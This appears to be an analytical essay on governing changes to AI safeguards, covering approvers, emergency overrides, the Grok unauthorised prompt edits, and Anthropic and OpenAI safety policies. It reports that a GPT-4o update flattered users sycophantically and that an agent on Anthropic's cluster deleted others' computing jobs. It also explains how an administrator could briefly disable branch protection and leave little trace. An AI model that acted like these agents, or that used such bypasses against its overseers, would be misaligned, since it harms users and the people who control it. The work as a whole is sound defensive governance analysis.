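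Google's default policy treats configuration supplied at deployment as code, so employees can't change parameters or command-line flags without review. Values that a program fetches while running need a separate control. The simplest is to keep the approved values in the repository, have an automatic job copy them to the servers, and make the settings panel read-only. The company can also keep the panel editable but require a second person to confirm each change, and have the servers reject any value that lacks a signed record of the confirmation. Neither method requires a full build, so a one-number change could still go live within minutes of approval.

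Changes to feature flags are particularly easy to miss because reviewers may have already approved the code for every setting. Suppose a flag chooses between an old classifier and a new one, and a third setting that somebody added for testing uses neither. The reviewer who approved that code presumably didn't agree that anyone could later select the third setting. The company has to require separate approval for changes to the flag, or remove the test setting from the version that users reach.

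### Rules that protect themselves

The last line of the sample file assigns the `.github` folder, where CODEOWNERS is stored, to a team responsible for the approval rules. Nobody can then change the list of code owners, or remove this line from it, without that team's approval. GitHub recommends this arrangement.

Branch protection is harder to secure because administrators can change its settings without a pull request. By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators. The company can extend the rules to them, but an administrator with permission to edit the rules could turn that option off, merge a change and turn it back on a minute later. Anyone who checked the settings before or after would see the main branch protected.

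To make this harder, a company can store the intended settings in a protected file and have an automatic job restore them whenever the live settings differ. It can also alert people who are not administrators to every settings change, and keep the log where administrators can't edit it. GitHub's *rulesets* let a company apply the same rules across many repositories, which leaves fewer separate copies of the rules to watch. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* recommends this for consistency.

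The SLSA specification requires a company to provide evidence that it has enforced each rule continuously since a particular version of the code. If someone turns off required review and adds a change while it is off, the company can claim continuous review only from a later version. An administrator can still make such a change, but turning the rule off even for a minute leaves evidence for anyone who checks the records. The company may erase parts of the history only for legal or privacy reasons, and the specification recommends that an administrator need at least one other trusted person's agreement to do so.

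At Google, defining or changing a deployment policy is a code change that needs review, and the company says it puts additional manual controls on the systems that enforce the policies. But a few people have to be able to repair those systems when they break, and these people could probably get around the rules. The company can realistically aim to keep that group small, make its members act in pairs and ensure that others find out if they get around the rules.

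### The emergency override

Sometimes the company can't wait for approval. The classifier may be crashing and taking down the whole chat service, or the deployment check itself may have failed and be blocking every release. If there is no official override, people will find another way to make the change, most likely through an administrator's account. That is worse than an official override because it may leave no record of the reason and alert nobody.

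Google's override is a flag that a developer adds to the deployment request, along with a written justification. The system logs the details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Notifying the security team matters because the service's owners may all be under the same pressure to get it running again. The commercial product has a similar feature, which Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* calls "breakglass".

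The override should also expire. Google's daily check finds jobs that started under the emergency procedure and reports them to their owners, but the company doesn't describe any automatic end date. Without one, a temporary fix can become permanent because people move on to other problems.

When the deadline passes without approval, the right response depends on the change. Suppose an engineer loosens the classifier on Friday night because it has started blocking nearly everything. If nobody has approved the looser threshold by Saturday night, returning to the last approved version is the cautious choice, even though some users will lose service again. But if she had tightened the classifier to stop a new jailbreak, returning to the last approved version would let the jailbreak work again when few staff are around to notice. For changes that strengthen a safeguard, it would be better to alert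 a more senior person at the deadline and leave the change in place. Often nobody can tell in advance whether a prompt edit makes a system safer, so a person needs to decide on those edits before the deadline.

Someone other than the engineer who used the override should review each use afterwards, including those that went well. If a team uses the override every week, either its approvers are too slow or the team has stopped treating the override as exceptional.

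### Grok in February and May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the clearest public example of people changing a live safeguard without approval. After the February edit about Musk and Trump, cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote, in a post that Willison preserved, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". He meant that xAI wanted users to be able to read them. A company can let everyone read a prompt and still let almost nobody edit it, but in February a single employee could apparently do so alone.

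The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For several hours, that version raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its internal policies. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company later blamed the same change for an answer that cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

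In the statement, which IT-Online also carried, xAI called the circumvented procedure a "code review process for prompt changes", so it apparently already reviewed prompts much as it reviewed code. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company didn't explain how the person had obtained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

Those omissions matter because the right fix depends on how the change got through. If an administrator was exempt from the review rule, xAI needed to remove the exemption. If someone edited the prompt directly on the live system, stricter repository rules would not have helped, and xAI needed its servers to reject unreviewed prompts. If someone used a colleague's account, the weakness was in how xAI verified its employees' identities. If a reviewer approved the change without reading it, every technical check could have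 worked as designed.

xAI made three promises in response, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* summarises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to its review process, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Outsiders can check the first promise fairly well, because xAI published the prompts and for a while kept them reasonably current. In July 2025 Willison (2025) could link to individual edits, including one that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. That November, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed published prompts for several Grok products, but none for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic was the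 only other company covered that published prompts, and it did so for its own web and mobile apps but not for customers who reach its models through their own software.

Since then xAI seems to have stopped publishing its prompts. In September 2026 its GitHub page showed that it had last updated the prompt repository on 18 November 2025, although it had updated several other repositories in August and September 2026. It would be surprising if the prompts hadn't changed in those ten months, since xAI had been correcting the product within days in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 Willison already described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat systems.

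The other two promises are much harder to check. xAI never specified the additional review checks, and it hasn't published what the monitoring team does or how quickly it responds. It also didn't return the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which included questions about safety practices and internal deployments. The old instructions stayed live for 16 hours in July 2025, which is some evidence that the monitoring wasn't working well two months after the promise. We can learn little about the review checks from that failure, because xAI traced it to different code.

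Publishing prompts can still be valuable. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that it would discourage companies from secretly steering users towards their owners' political opinions or their advertisers' products, because outsiders could catch them. The February episode supports this, since users found the instruction by reading the prompt. But they found it after it had gone live, and a public copy contains only what the company chooses to put in it.

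## Who may approve a change, and who may change the rules

GitHub can hold back the engineer's new threshold until a code owner approves it, but the company has to decide who should own the file. It also has to decide who can let her skip the rule and who can rewrite it. Suppose she wants to raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55:

- Someone who *approves the change* agrees that 0.55 can go live.
- Someone who *grants an exception* lets it go live before the jailbreak tests have finished, perhaps because a large customer is launching in the morning.
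- Someone who *amends the policy* decides that increases of up to 0.05 no longer need approval.

An approval or an exception affects one release, while an amendment to the rules affects every later one. If a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, ten increases of 0.05 would raise its blocking threshold from 0.50 to 1.00, and it would no longer block anything.

Companies should separate the powers to approve changes, grant exceptions and amend the policy, because each can substitute for the others. For example, a product manager who can't approve a change to a threshold could still make it by granting an exception or amending the policy.

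### Choosing the approver

An approver needs to understand the change, be free to refuse it and be available in time. Few people do well on all of these:

| Approver | Knowledge | Independence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Knows the code, perhaps not the hazard | Weak, since peers share deadlines and review each other's work | Minutes to hours |
| Specialist code owner | Best able to judge error rates and test data | Moderate, but may have the same manager as the author | Hours, if there are several owners |
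| Senior manager | Knows the business and the other safeguards, rarely the classifier | Depends on whose launch it is | Hours to days |
| Safety committee | Broad, but relies on written reports | Good if its members don't answer for the launch | Days to weeks |
| Board | Relies on what management provides | Can overrule the chief executive, but shares the company's financial interests | Weeks, or faster in a crisis |

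These are rough tendencies, and in a small company one person may appear in several rows. Still, they suggest different approvers for different powers.

The specialist code owner is the best person to approve the new threshold. A senior manager's signature adds little if the manager can't judge the quality of the test data, and it may make the specialist less careful. If the change weakens the safeguard, approval from a second specialist who reports to a different manager would add more than the senior manager's signature.

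The person who approves an exception needs less knowledge of the classifier, and more independence, than the person who approves an ordinary change. The specialist can explain what the missing tests might have found, and someone with no stake in the launch who is senior enough to disappoint the customer can decide whether to accept the risk. The engineer's manager is usually a poor choice because he is probably responsible for meeting the same deadline.

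Rule changes are rarely urgent, so a committee or board has time to consider them. But a board can't sensibly approve every edit to a list of files. It can approve the principle that safeguards need independent sign-off, let a safety committee decide which kinds of component count as safeguards, and let specialists maintain the list. The specialists could then add files routinely but would need the committee's agreement to remove one.

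Some companies might prefer to choose approvers by rank. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's store technology, planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The report, summarised in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, drew on internal briefs and emails that described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes, among other factors.

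Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. It also said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as fact and leaves out the denial. According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, CNBC found that someone had removed the point about generative AI from the memo before the meeting. That could mean that Amazon dropped an inaccurate explanation, or that it wanted to keep an embarrassing one from spreading. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that managers never adopted. This evidence is too weak to support citing Amazon as an example of mandatory senior sign-off.

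Rank is a poor way to choose who approves a change to a safeguard. A senior engineer from the payments team may know far less about a weapons classifier than a mid-level engineer who has spent two years testing it. Rank is more useful when the approver has to resist pressure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Frontier safety policies, developers' published rules for handling severe risks from their most capable models, are the main public source on who may approve changes to safety-critical code and who may change the approval rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight and a procedure for updates among the features these policies share. The policies mostly govern models and contain little about who may edit a classifier.

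Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board.

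The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already create much of it. The extra approval makes sense because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument easy to believe. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. The RSO makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so the RSO could presumably decide whether their own approval is enough.

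The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The policy gives the Trust a veto over some Risk Reports, but the Trust cannot veto changes to the policy itself. On paper, the board could therefore remove the Trust's veto after only consulting the trustees, though this is less likely because the Trust influences who sits on the board.

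Anthropic does not say who may grant exceptions. It promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in a later report. So outsiders might not learn of a temporary departure until after it has ended.

At OpenAI, one person has more of the power. The company's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and its September 2026 announcement about its Astra model still linked to that version. A Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on each release, and can decide without the group's participation. The group also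 makes recommendations on amendments to the framework, and the chief executive or delegate decides.

OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But reversal is weaker than prior approval, because the release goes ahead if the board does nothing. Anthropic's board must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so the report remains unapproved until the board acts.

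A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the newer framework's "Update and approval process" section, seven named roles or groups can propose updates, including the advisory group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and material updates go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". The section doesn't name anyone who approves an update.

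| Power | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a model go ahead | Chief executive and RSO, plus board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or delegate, normally after advice | No approver named; points to the 2025 framework |
| Depart from the usual safeguards or process | No approver named; Anthropic reports noteworthy departures | Chief executive or delegate can decide without the advisory group | No approver named |
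| Amend the document | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or delegate, after advice; board can reverse | Proposers named, but no approver |
| Change safeguard code | No rule | Several people for "critical infrastructure", without saying who | No rule |

Anthropic's policy mentions code review only in its recommendations for the whole industry, as one likely way to limit AI systems' opportunities for sabotage. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to a rule for code. For models with High capability, the lower of its two danger levels, it calls for a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems before deployment, and for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. However, these measures appear in a list of security controls, and OpenAI doesn't define critical infrastructure or say whether it includes classifier thresholds.

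A threshold change could also come under the 2025 framework indirectly. OpenAI's Safeguards Report sets out how well a model's protections work, and the framework applies again when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys the model makes that report no longer reasonably applicable. Suppose the report relied on a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests, and a new threshold cut that to 85%. The report would then describe a system no longer in use. But somebody would have to notice the connection, and an engineer editing one number may never have read the report. A company could solve this by noting beside each protected file which safety claims depend on it.

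It is also unclear how many decisions reach the advisory group. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group, which could mean every important decision or only those staff choose to refer.

### Advice and vetoes

OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies that the advisory group can't "filibuster". The company has a reasonable case for this, since a committee that could block a release by failing to reach a decision might delay an urgent fix. But experts without a veto can influence a release only if the person in charge takes their concerns seriously.

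In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The following month, it said that some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

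OpenAI had consulted the right people, and they had noticed that something was wrong. But its decision rule let favourable numbers outweigh a concern that the numbers didn't measure. Afterwards the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. The advisory group probably wouldn't have helped, because its framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, but not sycophancy.

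A veto for every tester would go too far. If twenty testers each object by mistake to 5% of good updates, and do so independently, the share of good updates that draws at least one objection is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A company that let any tester block a release would delay most of its good updates. Testers would also learn that raising a small doubt could set their colleagues back by weeks, and might stop mentioning small doubts.

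It would be better for an objection to stop the release until someone responds to it. The response could be a new test, a change to the model, or a written decision by a named senior person to accept the risk. The company could still overrule its testers, but not by letting their comments get lost among favourable results. The same approach would work for the classifier. If a chemist on the safeguards team objects to the new threshold but can't yet prove that it lets more harmful answers through, the engineer could run a test to find out.

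### Approving first and checking later

*Provisional approval* lets a change go ahead for a limited time before the checks are complete. Anthropic described a version of it in a public goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its model to behave. The goal included an alignment audit of certain new models, covering their behavioural tendencies and whether they acted in the spirit of the Constitution. Under the text preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), staff could start using a model internally for a limited time while its audit was still under way, as long as the RSO agreed, and Anthropic expected that the RSO usually would. Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within "a reasonable period of time". It would examine these decisions in its Risk Reports.

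There are good reasons to start internal use early. A model may behave differently in ordinary work than in a test, and employees can report problems that an audit would miss. Anthropic also noted that interpretability work, which studies a model's internal workings, might not be finished before the model's first release. If every internal use had to wait for that work, researchers would have less time with the model they were studying.

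Internal use can cause harm because staff give models access to code and computing clusters. An agent on one of Anthropic's clusters deleted other people's computing jobs. A company uses an emergency override only when something is already going wrong, but under Anthropic's goal, early deployment was the expected route. The audit therefore usually couldn't prevent harm during the first days or weeks of use. The people using the model would also have little reason to hurry an audit that might end their access to it.

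The weakest part was the phrase "a reasonable period". Anthropic could have set a date on which access would end unless the RSO renewed it, so that the model would be shut off if the audit was forgotten. It could also have limited what the model could do in the meantime, for example by withholding permission to change safeguard code or delete data.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It said it had made alignment assessments part of its normal work, though it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also wanted more time to consider which alignment goals were most effective. The only part it specifically promised to continue was updating the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It didn't say whether the RSO would keep granting provisional approval. The Responsible Scaling Policy still requires later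 Risk Reports to discuss certain internal deployments that began between reports, including how Anthropic decided on them and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

### When senior people can change the rule

Requiring a chief executive or board to approve a change makes it clear who is responsible. The requirement doesn't necessarily constrain them, because they can often amend it when it becomes inconvenient.

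Anthropic's best-known amendment took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a *highly capable* model (roughly, one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up) and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay as needed to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety.

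Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its specific promises don't cover.

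Critics usually reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest, which is when the new promise lapses. Competitors can use the same reasoning, and if every company continues because the others do, nobody finds out whether they would have stopped together. Anthropic's argument is weaker if some competitors would welcome a reason to join a pause than if all of them would ignore one. Either way, outsiders can rely on the new promise much less than on the old one, because its conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of other companies' unpublished work.

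The timing of an amendment can matter as well as its content. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under its ASL-3 security standard, which covers model theft. That same month, it first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a standard shortly before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the deadline played no part.

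OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

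If $s$ measures how protective a company's safeguards are, the condition is

$$s_{\text{OpenAI}} > s_{\text{other}}$$

Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other. But a developer with no such rule could lower OpenAI's minimum almost to its own level. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, which outsiders would find much harder to check than a public announcement. The advisory group also considers other companies' deployments in ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's conduct can influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

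Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the 2025 revision voluntarily and for its clearer risk categories, while others were concerned. OpenAI had previously said that it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part, and allowed the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI also tested models with their safeguards on under the old method.

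OpenAI's rules did apparently constrain it in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached Critical, the highest danger level. When OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, although others continued. OpenAI said the work had been very costly and had delayed its research. The break-in at Hugging Face gave it another reason to act, so the written rule may not have been the only reason for the pause.

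The framework was less effective at making OpenAI revise it in time. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after the company said it would "evolve" the framework, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical and linked to the old version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but this left the people best placed to write rules for a Critical model writing them after they already had one.

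The simplest way for companies to make amendments harder to misuse would be to judge any model or change already under review by the old rules. The chief executive could still relax a standard for next year, but not to get this week's launch through. Requiring notice before an amendment takes effect would also help. Anthropic publishes a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for material updates to its 2026 framework within 30 days of making them, so a new rule could be in use for a month before outsiders read it.

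Senior people can also get around a rule without amending it. Anthropic's industry recommendations for highly capable models include controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing a company's internal usage policy. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. A company can deny its chief executive permission to merge code or change branch protection, since few chief executives need to do either. But the chief executive can still tell an administrator to do it, and the administrator needs a safe way to refuse. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

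## What approval prevents and what it costs

An approver can read only so many changes in a day, and the rest have to wait. This delay is often the biggest drawback of requiring approval. Approvers do stop some harmful changes before they reach users, but it is hard to establish how many, because most of the measured evidence comes from ordinary software teams and financial firms and is mainly about broken services.

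### Why the wait grows so quickly

Suppose one specialist approves all safeguard changes and can handle ten a day on average. Changes arrive at random times, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time from submission to approval is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of changes she can handle in a day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. The time includes the review itself, which takes a tenth of a day on average.

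| Changes arriving per day | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to approval | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 45% | 0.18 days | 0.8 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Doubling arrivals from 4.5 to 9 changes a day makes approval take more than five times as long, even though the specialist can still keep up. This happens because she can't use an idle Monday morning to review changes that arrive on Tuesday. If four then arrive together, the last has to wait for the other three. At 9 changes a day she is busy 90% of the time, so she takes a long while to clear the backlog.

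Some changes also take much longer than the average. When nine changes arrive a day, about one in seven takes longer than two days, whereas at 4.5 a day, fewer than one in 200 takes longer than one day.

Real queues are often worse than this because approvers go to meetings and take holidays, and changes bunch up before a launch. If a second, equally busy person has to approve each change after the first person does, the total time doubles. A committee adds delay even if it has no backlog. If it meets every two weeks, a change that arrives at a random time waits a week on average.

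If an approver spends 45% of her time reviewing, filling the rest of her day with work that can't be interrupted would be a mistake, because her spare time keeps the queue short. Adding a second approver can help a great deal. If two equally fast approvers share a queue of nine changes a day, each change gets through in about one working hour. AI tools that write more code make the queue longer because they add changes without adding approvers.

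### Waiting encourages bundling

An engineer who expects approval within an hour will probably submit a threshold change by itself. If she expects to wait a week, she'll be tempted to include the prompt edit and the routing fix she had planned to submit later, so that she waits only once.

The approver then has a harder job. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs. For example, the new routing rule might send the classifier a kind of traffic that nobody used when testing the new threshold. A one-digit change that weakens the classifier is also easier to miss among several hundred edited lines.

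Bundling changes also makes them harder to reverse. If each change independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a bundle of ten has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one harmful change. When something goes wrong after release, the company has to work out which of the ten caused it or reverse them all, which might also remove a jailbreak fix.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) provides some survey evidence for this explanation. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, found that organisations with more approvals tended to deliver more slowly and in larger, less frequent releases. Both patterns were associated with a higher *change failure rate*, the share of released changes that cause a fault needing repair or reversal. DORA also warns of a vicious cycle in which a company adds an approval after a bad release to prevent another, which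 makes its releases larger and riskier.

### When approval pays

Approval before release is worth having when the harm it prevents is greater than what it costs:

$$p \times c \times L > R + d \times t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the change is harmful, $c$ is the chance that review catches a harmful change, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it. On the other side, $R$ is the cost of the reviewer's time, $d$ is the cost of each day's delay, and $t$ is the number of days.

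Suppose, using invented figures, that a change has a 1% chance of being harmful, review would catch 40% of harmful changes, and each one caught saves $500,000. Approval is then worth 1% × 40% × $500,000 = $2,000 per change. If the review costs $200 and each day of delay costs $1,000, the total cost is $1,200 when approval takes one day and $2,200 when it takes two, so approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.8 days.

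The specialist in the table takes one day to approve a change when nine arrive per day, and two days when 9.5 arrive. One extra change every two days is therefore enough to make a worthwhile approval rule wasteful, even if the rule and the approver's performance stay the same.

The company already sends her too many changes at nine a day. Going from eight to nine raises the average number waiting or under review from four to nine. Each of these costs $1,000 a day, so the additional change adds $5,000 a day in delay, mostly to other people's work, for $2,000 of benefit. With these figures, the company does best if it sends her eight changes a day and lets the least risky of the others go out after automatic tests. It could also add the second approver, which would save about $7,900 a day in delay at nine changes, while her full working day costs only $2,000 at $200 a review.

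An estimate of what approval prevents should credit the approver only with faults that automatic tests would have missed. The loss avoided depends on how quickly the company would otherwise have noticed and reversed the fault, so it is small for a wave of false refusals and large for harmful answers that users have already received. The share of faults the approver catches probably falls as the queue grows, because an approver with nine changes waiting will read each one faster. Requiring approval can also make engineers more or less likely to submit a harmful change. Some test more carefully because they know a specialist will read their work, while others test less because they trust the specialist to find their mistakes.

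The rule also leaves out wrong rejections. Blocking a good change causes a loss, so a company that counts only the faults an approver catches will overestimate her value.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Suppose a threshold change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. With the same 40% catch rate, approval is worth $40,000, which would justify almost 40 days of delay. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, approval is worth $400, which wouldn't justify even one day. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these two probabilities for a particular edit.

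It is easier to work backwards from the cost of approval. At $1,200, approval breaks even when the chance of the $10 billion loss is about 1 in 3.3 million. The company can then ask whether it is confident that the risk is lower than that. It reasonably could be for a change to the wording of a refusal message, but probably not for a change to a weapons classifier's threshold, so the threshold change needs approval even though its exact risk is unknown.

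This reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone can justify a delay by imagining a large enough disaster. The person asking for approval should be able to describe how the change would lead to the harm, as when tracing a hazard to a file. A huge possible loss also doesn't justify a slow queue. A second day would raise the catch rate if a specialist used it to run more jailbreak tests, but not if the change spent it waiting behind eight others.

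### Repairs that have to wait

Delaying most changes annoys an engineer and loses some business. Delaying the repair of a safeguard also allows more of the harm that the safeguard was meant to stop. Suppose a new jailbreak gets past the weapons classifier and each day of exposure does harm equivalent to $50,000. If approval of the repair is still worth $2,000 and uses $200 of reviewer time, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 52 minutes.

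Even $2,000 may be too high, because the main risk of the repair is a wave of false refusals, which is easy to reverse. When a change loosens the classifier, waiting is usually an inconvenience, but a mistake can be permanent. A company that makes both changes wait equally long is therefore too cautious about the repair.

The approver can reduce the problem by reviewing repairs first. Suppose one of the nine daily changes is a repair every second day, and she interrupts her other work to review it. In the simple model, repairs then take about a tenth of a day instead of a whole day, while the mean time for other changes rises only from 1 day to 1.05. DORA suggests the more ambitious goal of making the ordinary approval process fast and reliable enough for emergencies. An AI company that managed this would need its emergency override much less often.

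### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from surveys of people who work in software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. Its chapter on *Management Practices for Software* compares four arrangements: approval of every production change by an external body, approval only for high-risk changes, peer review, and no approval process. An external body here means a manager or a *change advisory board*, a committee that assesses and authorises changes.

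Forsgren and colleagues found that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from faults, but not with the change failure rate. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with delivery performance, and teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. The researchers concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all", and recommended peer review combined with automatic checks.

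DORA's 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people had similar results. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, which typically released software between once a month and once every six months. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group, so a company may benefit just from explaining its existing rules better.

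These results are good evidence that organisations with heavy approval processes tend to be slow, but much weaker evidence that approval fails to prevent faults, partly because the surveys explained faults poorly. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), one of the surveys behind *Accelerate*, had more than 9,200 respondents and found that the change failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice. In that survey, automated testing, which presumably does catch faults, correlated with faster delivery but not with fewer failures. If the measure was too rough to show the benefit of testing, it could easily have missed the benefit of approval.

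The researchers also left the change failure rate out of their definition of performance that year because it didn't correlate significantly with the other components. They measured stability by how quickly teams recovered from failure. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014), a summary by co-author Jez Humble, says external approval did "almost nothing to improve stability". This may only mean that approval didn't speed up recovery, though a reader could easily take it to mean that approval didn't reduce faults.

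Causation may also run the other way, since DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A survey would then find approvals and failures together even if the approvals helped. Company size may explain part of the pattern too. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested that this was due both to heavy controls and to systems whose parts are hard to change separately. A large bank could abolish its approval board and still have systems that are hard to change.

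Approval may also have two effects that roughly cancel out. Reviewers may catch some harmful changes, while the wait for approval may lead teams to combine changes into larger releases, which fail more often. A survey would then find no overall relationship. If so, a company that approved changes quickly would get most of the benefit without the larger releases, but these surveys didn't test quick approval separately.

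Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, thought the analysis was careful but worried that surveys record people's perceptions and that the sample might not represent the industry. He wanted other researchers to confirm the results with different methods, and admitted in the foreword that he might be too ready to believe findings that supported his own advice. Other readers have been less cautious. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, infers from a correlation in the 2019 report that heavy change management "actually increased risk".

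The research firm Forrester found in *The New Change Management* that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, meaning that services were working more of the time. Sending every change to an approval board, whatever its risk, didn't correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate. Forrester also argues that *Accelerate* doesn't disprove change control, because the book compares centralised with decentralised approval. This seems right. But the article doesn't explain how Forrester decided which change management was "effective". If staff rated their own company's process, those at companies with few outages would probably have rated it highly.

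### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, had better data. Its review, *Implementing Technology Change*, which Regulation Tomorrow dates to February 2021, used records of changes and incidents from 23 firms, as well as questionnaires and workshops. The review covers more than a million changes that the firms made in 2019.

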